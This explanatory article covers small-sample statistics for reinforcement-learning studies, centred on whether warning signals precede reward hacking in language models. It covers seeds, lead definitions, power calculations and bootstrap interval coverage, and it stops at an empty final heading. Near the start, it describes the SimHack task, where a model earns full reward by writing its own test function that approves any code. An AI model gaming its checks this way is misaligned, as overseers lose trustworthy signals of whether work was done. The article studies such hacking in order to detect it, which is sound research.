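# How Many Training Runs Show That a Signal Precedes Reward Hacking? Random Seeds and Small-Sample Statistics in Reinforcement Learning

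## Seeds, onsets and leads: what is being estimated

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It happens in the reinforcement learning of language models, and researchers have looked for warning signals, which are quantities measured during training that rise before the hacking does. Because training is expensive, the evidence for such a signal tends to come from a handful of runs. If the signal rose before hacking began in five runs out of five, what does that show?

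A signal that rises before reward hacking in five out of five runs is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests. A signal that comes first in only 70% of runs will still come first in all five in about one study in six (own calculation). The score also doesn't measure how long before the hacking the signal rose, which matters to anyone who wants to stop the run in time. Working out what the five runs do establish requires deciding what counts as a run, when hacking "begins", and which quantity the runs are supposed to estimate.

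### Rewards and hacks

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output in response to a prompt, a program scores the output, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more probable. One round of this, over a batch of prompts, is a step. A run is one complete training, often hundreds of steps long. The recipe is the starting model, data, algorithm and settings, which researchers hold fixed when they repeat a run. The score is called a proxy reward because training optimises it in place of a goal that is harder to measure.

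*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) introduces a coding task in which a model can score well without solving the problem. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but does not show that function. The model can therefore write its own `run_tests()` that approves anything, and the scoring program will run it. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and code that passes either the real tests or the model's version earns 3 more, so a worthless program that compiles can still earn the full 3.5.

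Their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. It then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

When all sixteen outputs in a group fail in the same way, comparing them provides no training signal. But if one of them is a hack, it scores far higher than the others, and training strongly reinforces it. So while hacks are still rare, the step at which a run first produces one depends partly on luck, and two runs of the same recipe can diverge at that point.

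### What a seed fixes, and what it leaves open

A seed is a number that starts a generator of pseudo-random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed five places where chance enters training: the network's initial weights, the choice of data for each update, the agent's random choice of actions, the environment, and the arithmetic of the graphics processor (GPU). They controlled all five in a program that learns the Atari game Breakout, and five runs were then identical. Next they let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. When only the initial weights varied, the final scores had a standard deviation of 44% of their mean. The figure was 38% for an unpredictable environment, 17% for random actions and 7% for the choice of data. GPU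 arithmetic alone, with every seed fixed, gave 12%. Five runs per source are too few to rank the sources with any confidence. The difference between initial weights and random actions, for example, was not statistically significant.

A language model has usually already been trained when reinforcement learning begins, so its initial weights need not vary between runs. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that click on items on a computer screen, the seed determines which 8,000 training prompts are used, their order and the sampling of outputs, while the starting model is identical byte for byte. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the order of the data and the initial weights of only a small trainable add-on to the model. Deng and colleagues use "seed" in two ways. One kind of seed is part of the training recipe and sets the order of the prompts. The other distinguishes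 repeated runs of that recipe, which all use the same prompt order.

If a study reshuffles the prompts for every run, its chance variation includes the effect of prompt order, which Deng and colleagues count as a change of recipe. Its runs may well differ more for that reason. "Five seeds" can therefore describe quite different tests of the same signal in different papers.

A run can vary even with a fixed seed. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can depend on how much work the machine is handling at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model answered one question 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next word. It gave 80 different answers. With software that kept the order of additions constant regardless of load, all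 1,000 answers were the same.

Such differences can grow during training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and measured how often it admitted that an attempt had failed, which did not affect the reward. They kept the seed and the data schedule fixed and changed only how the hardware divided each batch of work, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations, the final admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%. All five repeats of one configuration reproduced its result bit for bit.

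So a researcher who runs one seed five times on the same machine may get five copies of a single run, while moving that seed to another machine may produce a new run without the researcher knowing it. Some developers now remove this ambiguity. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. This makes a run repeatable, but the run may still be atypical of its recipe.

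### Onset, signal and lead

The hack rate is the share of a model's sampled outputs at a given step that earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Onset is the first step at which the hack rate meets a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at one half. By default they sample 16 outputs for each of 16 prompts per step, so onset is the first step with at least 128 hacks among 256 outputs. A precursor signal is a quantity measured during training, such as average output length or a reading from inside the network, that someone claims will cross its own threshold before onset. The lead is the onset step minus the step at which the signal crosses its threshold in the same run.

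In a hypothetical run, the signal fires at step 112 and the hack rate reaches one half at step 150, so the lead is 38 steps. If the signal had fired at step 160, it would have come too late to serve as a warning, with a lead of −10 steps.

The lead of 38 steps depends on both thresholds. If the hack rate in that run had already passed 10% at step 120, a researcher who defined onset by 10% would report a lead of 8 steps from the same run. Sampling noise also affects the lead. A model whose underlying hack rate is 45% will show 50% or more in about 6% of steps, even if its 256 outputs were independent of one another (own calculation), so a hack rate that stays just below the threshold for a while will produce an early onset by chance. Researchers can still use this definition, but they should fix the thresholds before they look at the runs, because thresholds tuned on five runs will overstate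 the lead in those five.

Some runs end before onset. If training stops at step 400 with the hack rate still low, we know only that onset would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such a run censored. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for these runs. This convention is simple, but it makes onsets look earlier than they are, and it would also understate leads if applied to them.

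### Four claims in one phrase

"Early warning" can mean that the signal usually comes first. Lead reliability is the probability that the signal fires before onset in a new run that goes on to hack. If the signal fired first in five out of five such runs, that proportion is an estimate of lead reliability. But a signal that always fires one step before onset is perfectly reliable and nearly useless, so a claim of early warning normally includes the typical lead as well. If the five leads were 9, 31, 38, 52 and 90 steps, the median would be 38 and the mean 44.

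An operator who needs 20 steps to inspect the outputs and halt the run has to know how often the lead falls below 20, which the median does not show. In the invented data, this happened in one run out of five. For onset times, Deng and colleagues likewise predict the 20th percentile as well as the median. The 20th percentile is the step that 80% of runs pass before hacking takes over, and it serves as a cautious figure for planning. Estimates from five runs are least reliable at the short end of the range, because only the shortest one or two leads carry much information about it. A sixth run of the same recipe has a one in six chance of a lead shorter than any seen so far (own calculation).

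Another claim is that one signal beats another, and the other signal may be very simple. An alarm set to ring at step 100, regardless of the model's behavior, will precede every onset after step 100. If hacking began after that step in all five runs, the alarm also scores five out of five without measuring anything. The hack rate itself, with a low threshold such as 5%, is another simple baseline. A more elaborate signal has to do better than these to be worth computing, and the comparison should include runs that never hack. Lead reliability excludes those runs by definition, so an oversensitive signal can score very well on it while raising false alarms in the runs it leaves out.

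### Why the run is the unit of evidence

By step 150 the invented run, at 256 outputs a step, has produced 38,400 outputs but only one lead. All the outputs at a given step come from the same weights, and those weights depend on what happened at every earlier step, including the chance appearance of the first hack. Sampling more outputs measures this run's hack rate more precisely but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the next run.

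The training run is the unit of analysis for each of the four claims. A run contributes one yes or no to the estimate of lead reliability, and one number to the estimates of typical and short leads. In a comparison of two signals, each run in which researchers measured both contributes one difference between them. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) applies the same principle in another setting. It has ten seeds with three test episodes each, and it averages the episodes within each seed, so the analysis uses ten numbers rather than thirty. Feng and colleagues also use the retraining run as their main unit of analysis.

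Branches of a run are a harder case. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of training at step 150 and continued from it ten times, changing only the random sampling. In the test with the widest spread, out of eight, the admission rate ended between 11% and 88%, so much was evidently still undecided at step 150. But the ten continuations share half of their history, and a signal that had fired at step 112 would have done so in all ten, so counting them as ten independent leads would overstate the evidence.

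How much this matters varies from case to case. The three seeds in *WinDOM* gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other on every test reported, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found variation between training runs roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. In twenty repeated runs by Feng and colleagues, the admission rate varied 3.9 times as much as the share of puzzles solved, so steady accuracy does not guarantee that other measures are steady. Estimating the spread of onsets therefore requires repeated runs with measured onsets, and Deng and colleagues have collected many of these.

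A single run can show that something happens. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, used one training run per condition and states that it has no estimate of run-to-run variance. Its main finding is a collapse in 100% of cases at every setting tried, and a lucky run is an implausible explanation for that. But a single run is very little evidence that a signal precedes reward hacking, because that is a claim about how often the signal comes first.

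### Intervals, coverage and power

A confidence interval is a range calculated from the observed runs. If researchers repeated the whole study many times with fresh runs, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals should contain the true lead or the true reliability. A method's coverage is how often its intervals actually contain the true value. If a method for 95% intervals has only 80% coverage, it misses the true value one time in five instead of one in twenty, and readers cannot tell this from the interval itself. This problem tends to arise with small samples; *Learning POMDP World Models* warns that the textbook interval can mislead in some cases even with ten seeds.

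An interval also reflects only the sources of randomness that the study varied. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained each configuration once and calculated its intervals over test requests, and it states that they "do not describe variation across training runs". Similarly, if five runs all use the same prompt order, their interval applies only to that order.

A false positive is a study that finds an effect where none exists, whereas a false alarm is a signal that fires in a run that never hacks. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. A rule can have a low false positive rate and still have low power. In the five-run example, suppose researchers accept a signal as better than a coin toss only if it comes first in all five runs. A signal that is no better than a coin toss will pass in one study out of 32, or about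 3%, but one that truly comes first in 80% of runs will pass in only about a third of studies (own calculations).

The 3% chance applies to one signal chosen in advance. A team that tries thirty uninformative signals on the same five runs should expect about one of them to score five out of five.

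## Identical runs that looked like different algorithms, and the power calculation that followed

A well-known false positive in reinforcement learning comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot. The discussion that followed led to a method for deciding how many runs a comparison needs.

### Ten runs in two groups

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a task that rewards a simulated two-legged body for running. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, and changed only the random seed between runs. They then split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

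To check this, they used a two-sample t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the individual runs. They reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. There was none here, because the same recipe had produced all ten runs.

It isn't entirely clear what they tested. The caption describes an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution", which suggests that they ran a test at each point along the curves and averaged the results. The published t-value and p-value fit this reading, because they can't both come from a single test. With five runs against five, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002 (own calculation).

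Reducing each run to one number before testing is simpler than averaging a test statistic over the learning curve. A run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next, so a hundred points along the curve provide far fewer than a hundred independent comparisons. The average of these correlated t-values also doesn't follow the t distribution, so standard t tables don't apply to it.

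Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. One of these splits puts the five best runs against the five worst, and almost any ten runs would look like two algorithms if divided this way. A random split would produce this division less than 1% of the time, but a correctly calibrated test at the 5% level should still find a significant difference in about six of the 126 splits (own calculations). The published split therefore shows that a false positive can happen with five runs per group, but provides little evidence of how often. The researchers also tried a second algorithm and a second task, and highlighted HalfCheetah as the case where the curves separated most clearly, so it was probably not a typical example.

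Ten runs can also supply only limited evidence. A permutation test ranks the observed gap among the gaps from all 126 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008 (own calculation). The published p-value of 0.0016 can be lower only because the t-test adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Reporting the best runs

Henderson and colleagues also counted the runs behind the results in seven earlier papers. Five used between three and nine runs. The other two averaged only their best runs, listed as "top-5" for one and "top-2, top-3" for the other.

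If scores follow a normal distribution, the best two of five runs average 0.83 standard deviations above the method's true mean (own calculation). A researcher who compares the average of those two runs with the average of all five runs of a rival method will usually see an improvement, even if the two methods are identical.

A milder version can arise unintentionally when researchers run a training recipe once, write a paper around the result and add more seeds later. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO on competition mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. The gain was 4.4 points with the seed used for the main experiment, and 3.4 and 2.3 points with the other two. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), the original run got 69.2% of trivia questions right, compared with 67.7% and 67.2% for two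 later seeds.

The first of three runs will be the highest a third of the time by chance, so neither case is evidence of selection. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the original run of one baseline was the highest of three, and the original run of another was the lowest. Still, the average over all the seeds is a better estimate than the first run, and in the first two papers it is less favorable.

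### How often the tests go wrong

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) gave a cleaner demonstration in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They took two sets of five HalfCheetah runs and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes. They then compared the sets with two tests. One of them, Welch's t-test, which allows the sets to have different spreads, gave a p-value of 0.031.

The other test, a bootstrap, draws five scores with replacement from each group, takes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of those differences is the confidence interval, and the test reports a difference if the interval excludes zero. Here the interval ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward. Both tests found a difference between two sets of runs of the same program, a standard implementation of the DDPG algorithm.

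They then measured how often identical algorithms appear to differ. From 42 runs of one algorithm they drew two random groups of equal size, tested for a difference, and repeated the draw many times for group sizes from 2 to 21. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every positive result was false. With five runs per group and a nominal error rate of 5%, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. The draws all reuse the same 42 runs, so the exact rates may not carry over to other algorithms. The bootstrap test does worse because five scores represent the extremes of a distribution poorly, so an interval built by resampling them is too narrow. Welch's test corrects for this by requiring a larger difference when the groups are small.

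Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended the comparison to six tests. They used simulated scores drawn from distributions of several shapes, along with 192 real runs each of two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3. In 2018 they had warned against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs per group, and they now raised that minimum to 50. They also ruled out the permutation test with fewer than 10 runs per group.

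Rank-based tests, which textbooks often recommend for small or skewed samples, produced many false positives when one group came from a skewed distribution and the other from a symmetric one, and larger samples made the problem worse. When the second group was both skewed and more variable, Welch's test had a false positive rate of about 10% even in large samples. This matters for hacking onsets because there is no reason to expect waiting times to follow a symmetric bell curve.

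### Deriving the number of runs

Henderson and colleagues suggested using power analysis to choose the number of runs, rather than recommending a fixed number. Colas and colleagues then worked out the calculation for reinforcement learning. It relates the number of runs, the size of the difference, the spread between runs, and the false positive and false negative rates. Given any four of these, you can calculate the fifth.

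Suppose we run each of two training recipes *n* times, and the final scores for each recipe have a standard deviation of σ between runs. The average of *n* runs has a variance of σ²/*n*. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/*n*, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) is σ√(2/*n*).

We declare a difference when the observed gap exceeds z_α standard errors. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. If the true difference is δ, the observed gap will scatter around δ. We want it to clear the bar in 80% of studies, so the bar has to lie 0.84 standard errors below δ. That second number is z_β. Putting the two conditions together gives

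δ = (z_α + z_β) σ √(2/*n*),

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ².

For example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs and we want to detect a gain of 3 points. The two z-values sum to 2.80, which squared is about 7.85. Then *n* = 2 × 7.85 × 16 / 9, or about 28 runs of each recipe (own calculation).

Only the ratio of σ to δ matters. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation always takes about 16 runs per arm (an arm is one side of a comparison), and halving the difference quadruples the number. Solving the formula for δ shows that five runs per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more (own calculation). The true figure is closer to 2, because the formula treats σ as known, while a real study has to estimate it from the same few runs.

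In simulations, Colas and colleagues needed more than 50 runs per arm to reach 80% power for a difference of half a standard deviation, close to 20 for one standard deviation, and a bit more than 10 for two. The formula gives 63, 16 and 4 (own calculation). It is a fair guide for small and moderate effects but gives far too few runs for large ones.

### The pilot study problem

The formula requires a value for σ, and a pilot study is the natural source. Colas and colleagues worked through an example with two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. In a pilot of five runs each, the first version averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the second averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. The gap of 1,382 was significant under the bootstrap test but not under Welch's test, which gave a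 p-value of 0.1.

Their power calculation showed that five runs would miss a true gap of 1,382 about 51% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. They ran ten, and this time Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.0037. The calculation used a one-sided test, which assumes the researcher already knows which version should win. A two-sided test needs about 12 runs (own calculation).

The pilot's estimates of spread were not very reliable. The first version looked more variable than the second after five runs, but less variable after ten. Such errors matter because the formula for the number of runs squares σ. In another example, a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per arm to detect. A researcher whose five-run pilot underestimated the spread by 40%, an unlucky but plausible error, would conclude that 7 were enough. The paper therefore recommends a pilot of at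 least 20 runs, and then more runs than the formula prescribes.

A pilot of 20 runs isn't feasible for most language-model training, where three runs is common. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it (own calculation). The number of runs required at the upper end of that interval is more than a hundred times the number required at the lower end. This caveat applies to nearly every figure in the next few paragraphs.

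### Spread in language-model training

Several papers from 2026 repeated reinforcement learning runs on a language model, usually with three seeds. Scores averaged over several benchmarks varied fairly little between seeds. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points for accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports 0.40 to 0.60 over six math benchmarks. For agents that answer research questions, *DAGent* (2026) reports less than 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

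Scores on a single benchmark can vary much more. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, three GRPO runs averaged between 49.50 and 50.22 over six tests, but their scores on one of those tests, a small set of competition problems, ranged from 24.17 to 26.46. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which coding agents try to improve a small language model, found standard deviations mostly between one and three points, but 5.6 on mathematics for one agent and 6.9 on programming for another.

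The spread may also differ between the two recipes in a comparison. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a vision-language model from two different starting points, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. Even if the true spreads were equal, three runs per starting point would produce a ratio this extreme about 6% of the time (own calculation).

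One of the largest spreads comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked examples and there is no reward. The Greek-language study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained one recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The study calculated that it would need about 11 seeds per arm to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power rather than the usual 80%, and about 40 per arm to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. It did not have the budget for either number of seeds.

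They also remark that these scores, two close together and one far below, look more like the result of an occasional failure than ordinary noise. If so, a standard deviation is a poor summary. It would be more useful to know how often the failure occurs, but three runs are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 50%.

The same set of runs can be large enough to answer one question but far too small for another. *QLPO* aims to shorten a model's answers without making them worse. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method and GRPO differ by 0.3 points of accuracy, and by the formula, detecting a true difference of that size takes about 36 runs per arm. Average answer length falls from 9,256 tokens to 6,753, which takes only two or three runs per arm to detect (own calculations). The paper likewise treats the accuracy difference as small relative to seed variation and bases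 its case on length.

### Verma's variance budget

Verma (2026) applies the formula to his own experiments in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a record of his work training language models on one or a few GPUs. He puts the standard deviation between his runs at about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power then takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. He concludes that most of the small gains people report in this field, including most of his own, come from too few seeds to meet this standard.

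The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on his value for σ, as the following table shows (own calculations).

| Standard deviation between runs | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 points | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 44 | 99 | 393 |

Detecting a 2-point gain takes a handful of seeds with the spreads that the 2026 papers report for averages over several benchmarks, and about a hundred with Verma's spread. (The smallest entries are too low, for the reason given above.) Someone planning a study can't use either figure and has to measure the spread of the quantity being studied.

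Verma warns that it is easy to measure the wrong standard deviation. A single run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive steps, and the standard deviation of their scores is simple to compute. It doesn't belong in the formula, because two runs can each be very steady and still settle ten points apart. The uncertainty from a limited number of test questions doesn't belong there either.

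*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trained a second seed for three of its configurations and calls the pair "variance indicators, not distributions". But it then pools 21,342 answers to individual questions across the two seeds to obtain a p-value of 0.00027 for its main improvement. For a claim about the training method, the sample is still two runs of each of those configurations.

Researchers can detect a given difference by training more seeds or by reducing the spread in results. Verma reports that a version of his setup with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. A larger test set also reduces the spread, but only the part that comes from imprecise measurement.

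He does allow some claims from a single seed, such as speed measurements, because many measurements within one run can give a precise answer. He excludes the claim that a method is stable across runs.

### Two averages, or two events in one run

All of this concerns a comparison between two average scores. The claim that a signal precedes reward hacking involves only one training recipe, and it is about whether the signal appears before the hacking in each run and how far apart they are.

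Part of the power calculation also applies to leads. Each run that goes on to hack gives one lead, and we can ask how many runs it takes to show that the average lead is greater than zero. The answer depends on the spread of the leads, which we can't estimate from final accuracy. The spread of onsets isn't a reliable substitute either, because the signal and the onset come from the same run and may shift together. If a late first hack delays both by a hundred steps, the lead stays the same.

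Similar pairing helps in *The Illusion of Diversity*, which trained its own method and GRPO on the same three seeds. On the smaller of its two models, its method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the two methods had varied independently, the standard deviation of these differences would have been about 0.76 (own calculations). Three differences are too few to be sure that sharing seeds caused the smaller spread. Pairing might help as much for leads, or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to measure the leads.

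Final scores also contain no information about timing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics for 200 steps with two seeds. The runs finished within four points of each other, but one reached its best accuracy at step 150 and then declined, while the other peaked at the last step. That gap of about fifty steps could easily be longer than a warning signal's lead over reward hacking.

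The signal can also come after the hacking in some runs even when the average lead is convincingly above zero. Suppose leads are normally distributed with an average of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 20. Sixteen runs would typically give a 95% interval from about 9 to 31 steps. But in about one run in six, the signal would come after the hacking had begun (own calculations).

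## How well bootstrap intervals do when checked against hundreds of runs

The textbook interval for an average lead assumes that leads follow a bell curve, and five runs are too few to check this. The percentile bootstrap doesn't need that assumption, which is a large part of its appeal in reinforcement learning. Researchers can check whether its 95% intervals contain the true average 95% of the time by training one recipe hundreds of times, treating the average of all those runs as the true one, and counting how often intervals from small subsets contain it. That rate depends heavily on whether the runs come from many tasks or from one.

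### Five leads, resampled

Colas and colleagues used a resampling method called the percentile bootstrap on two groups of runs, and it works on a single group too. For example, the invented leads of 9, 31, 38, 52 and 90 steps average 44. One draw of five with replacement might give 31, 31, 52, 9 and 90, which average 42.6. The interval spans the middle 95% of the averages from thousands of such draws. Five leads allow only 3,125 equally likely draws, so we can also compute the interval exactly. It runs from about 22 to 69 steps (own calculation).

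The bootstrap resamples existing runs instead of training new ones, which works poorly with only five runs. For the same leads, the textbook interval, which uses Student's t distribution, runs from 7 to 81 steps, and the bootstrap interval is only 63% as wide. This is partly because a resample contains repeats and so varies less than five new runs would, which makes the interval about 11% too narrow. The rest of the difference arises because the bootstrap does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between runs from five values. For normal data, cutting off 2.5% of the resampled averages at each end puts the limits 1.96 standard errors from the average, while the t interval uses 2.78 to account for that uncertainty. If leads were normally distributed, the t interval would contain the true average 95% of the time and the bootstrap interval about 85% (own calculations).

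Percentile bootstrap intervals do worse when the data are skewed. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), a guide for statistics instructors, explains that when a sample appears to come from a distribution with a long right tail, a good interval has to extend far to the right, because the sample may contain too few values from that tail. The percentile interval does extend farther on that side, but even in large samples it has only about a third of the asymmetry of a properly corrected interval.

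### Pooling many tasks

Reinforcement learning benchmarks usually contain many tasks, and researchers want an interval for a single score that summarises all of them. The stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies it to 56 Atari games with three runs of each, or 168 runs in all. Each resample draws three scores with replacement from each game's three, so every game keeps the same weight, and the summary score is computed from the 168 drawn values. This is repeated 50,000 times, and the middle 95% of the summary scores forms the interval.

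Three scores give only ten distinct resamples, ignoring order, so a bootstrap interval for one game is very coarse. Across 56 games, these resamples can combine in 10⁵⁶ ways (own calculation), so the summary score varies almost smoothly.

The choice of summary statistic also matters. Atari scores usually count random play as 0 and an average human as 1, but a few games allow scores far above 1. Two well-known algorithms score above 50 on the game James Bond, enough to dominate their averages. A median over games avoids this but ignores most of the data, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages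 the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it drops 65 scores at each end and averages the middle 130.

### The Atari 100k re-analysis

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know how much published rankings depended on luck. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm only 100,000 steps of practice, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms, plus a variant of one of them, 100 times on every game. A further 100 runs per game of an algorithm called DER brought the total to 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool to see how much a typical published result would have changed with different runs.

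The medians changed a great deal with more runs. In the original papers, the algorithm OTR had a higher median than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. For SPR, the strongest new algorithm in one comparison, the expected median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average improvement of 0.08 over a rival. This difference is bias rather than noise, because a median of noisy averages can be systematically too high or too low even when each average is correct on average. The paper concludes that a reliable median on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs per game.

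The clearest reversal came instead from scoring two algorithms differently. The paper that introduced CURL reported a higher median than DER's, but CURL's score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by its best evaluation too, it came out far above CURL's published result. DER was also ahead when both were scored at the end of training. Running more seeds would not have fixed the original comparison, and a confidence interval would not have revealed the problem.

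Noise can also hide a real improvement. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it became clear with more runs. "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" therefore advises against reading "not significant" as "no difference", and recommends intervals over significance tests.

### The coverage test

Agarwal and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals using 200 runs of DER on each game. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 sets of runs without replacement, computed a 95% interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the value calculated from all 200 runs. Of the four kinds of bootstrap they compared, the percentile method had the best coverage while keeping its intervals narrow. It beat BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), a refinement that theory generally favours. The percentile method's coverage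 was good for both the median and the interquartile mean from about ten runs per game. With three runs its intervals were too narrow, and the paper suggests that researchers might then set a higher nominal level to get true 95% coverage.

An average over many games has a nearly normal distribution because skew in individual games tends to average out. Pooling the runs also gives a stable estimate of the spread. But the resamples from each game's runs still vary too little, no matter how many games are added. The table gives the approximate coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval for an average, assuming normally distributed scores (own calculations).

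| Runs per task | One task | Average over very many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |

As in the Atari test, the right-hand column shows intervals that are too narrow with three runs and close to correct with ten. Ten runs per game on 26 games requires training 260 agents.

Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the coverage test for the average score on each game separately. These intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, compared with 5 to 10 when the games were pooled, and on many games coverage was still below 95% with 30 runs. They say that bootstrapping a single task is less useful when there are few runs. These results are closer to those of Colas and colleagues, who compared algorithms on one task at a time and called for 50 runs per group.

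Even these figures slightly overstate how well the intervals do. A set of 30 runs drawn from 200 makes up 15% of the pool that defines the "true" average, so the set's average is about 8% closer to it than the average of 30 new runs would be to the real average (own calculation). The paper attributes some coverage figures above 95%, for larger sets, to its finite pool.

### A failure that ten runs usually miss

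In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each possible action, on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. They computed several intervals for its average score from ten runs and compared them with the average of 250 runs. Four of the intervals, including those from Student's t and the percentile bootstrap, missed the 250-run average, and all four made DQN look better than it was.

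This happened because about 5% of DQN runs on this task do extremely badly, and none of the ten runs was one of them. The chance of seeing no such failure in ten runs is 60%, so this was the likely outcome. Without a failure in the sample, the average is too high and the spread is too small. Resampling can only repeat runs already in the sample, so it can't produce the missing failure.

One of their intervals, based on a Bernstein bound, did contain the true average. The bound holds for any distribution of scores within known limits, but it makes the interval very wide. On PuddleWorld, the interval covered most of the possible averages. In their example, detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with the Bernstein interval and only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

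Coverage can be guaranteed only if the scores are limited in some way. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage. If the data could come from any distribution with a finite average, no method can both guarantee 95% coverage of that average and return a useful interval, because a very rare, extreme value can shift the average by any amount and still be missing from nearly every sample. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the runs they haven't seen. On PuddleWorld, the implicit assumption was that none of those runs failed.

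Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, and about 30 for an accurate estimate of the average. They say these numbers are for "this specific example", and people should not quote them as a general rule. The numbers may be too low even for PuddleWorld. With a failure rate of 5%, a set of 20 runs contains no failures 36% of the time, and a set of 30 contains none 21% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs (own calculations). The figures of 20 and 30 probably describe the particular runs in the study, which must have included some failures, rather than how often such studies would succeed.

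*CRAX* (2026), which presents a fast simulator for testing agents that have to respect safety limits, provides more evidence that a narrow interval can be misleading. It reports 20 training runs of every baseline algorithm on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three runs, and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, however, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30% to either side with 20 runs, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

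### Later tests of the bootstrap

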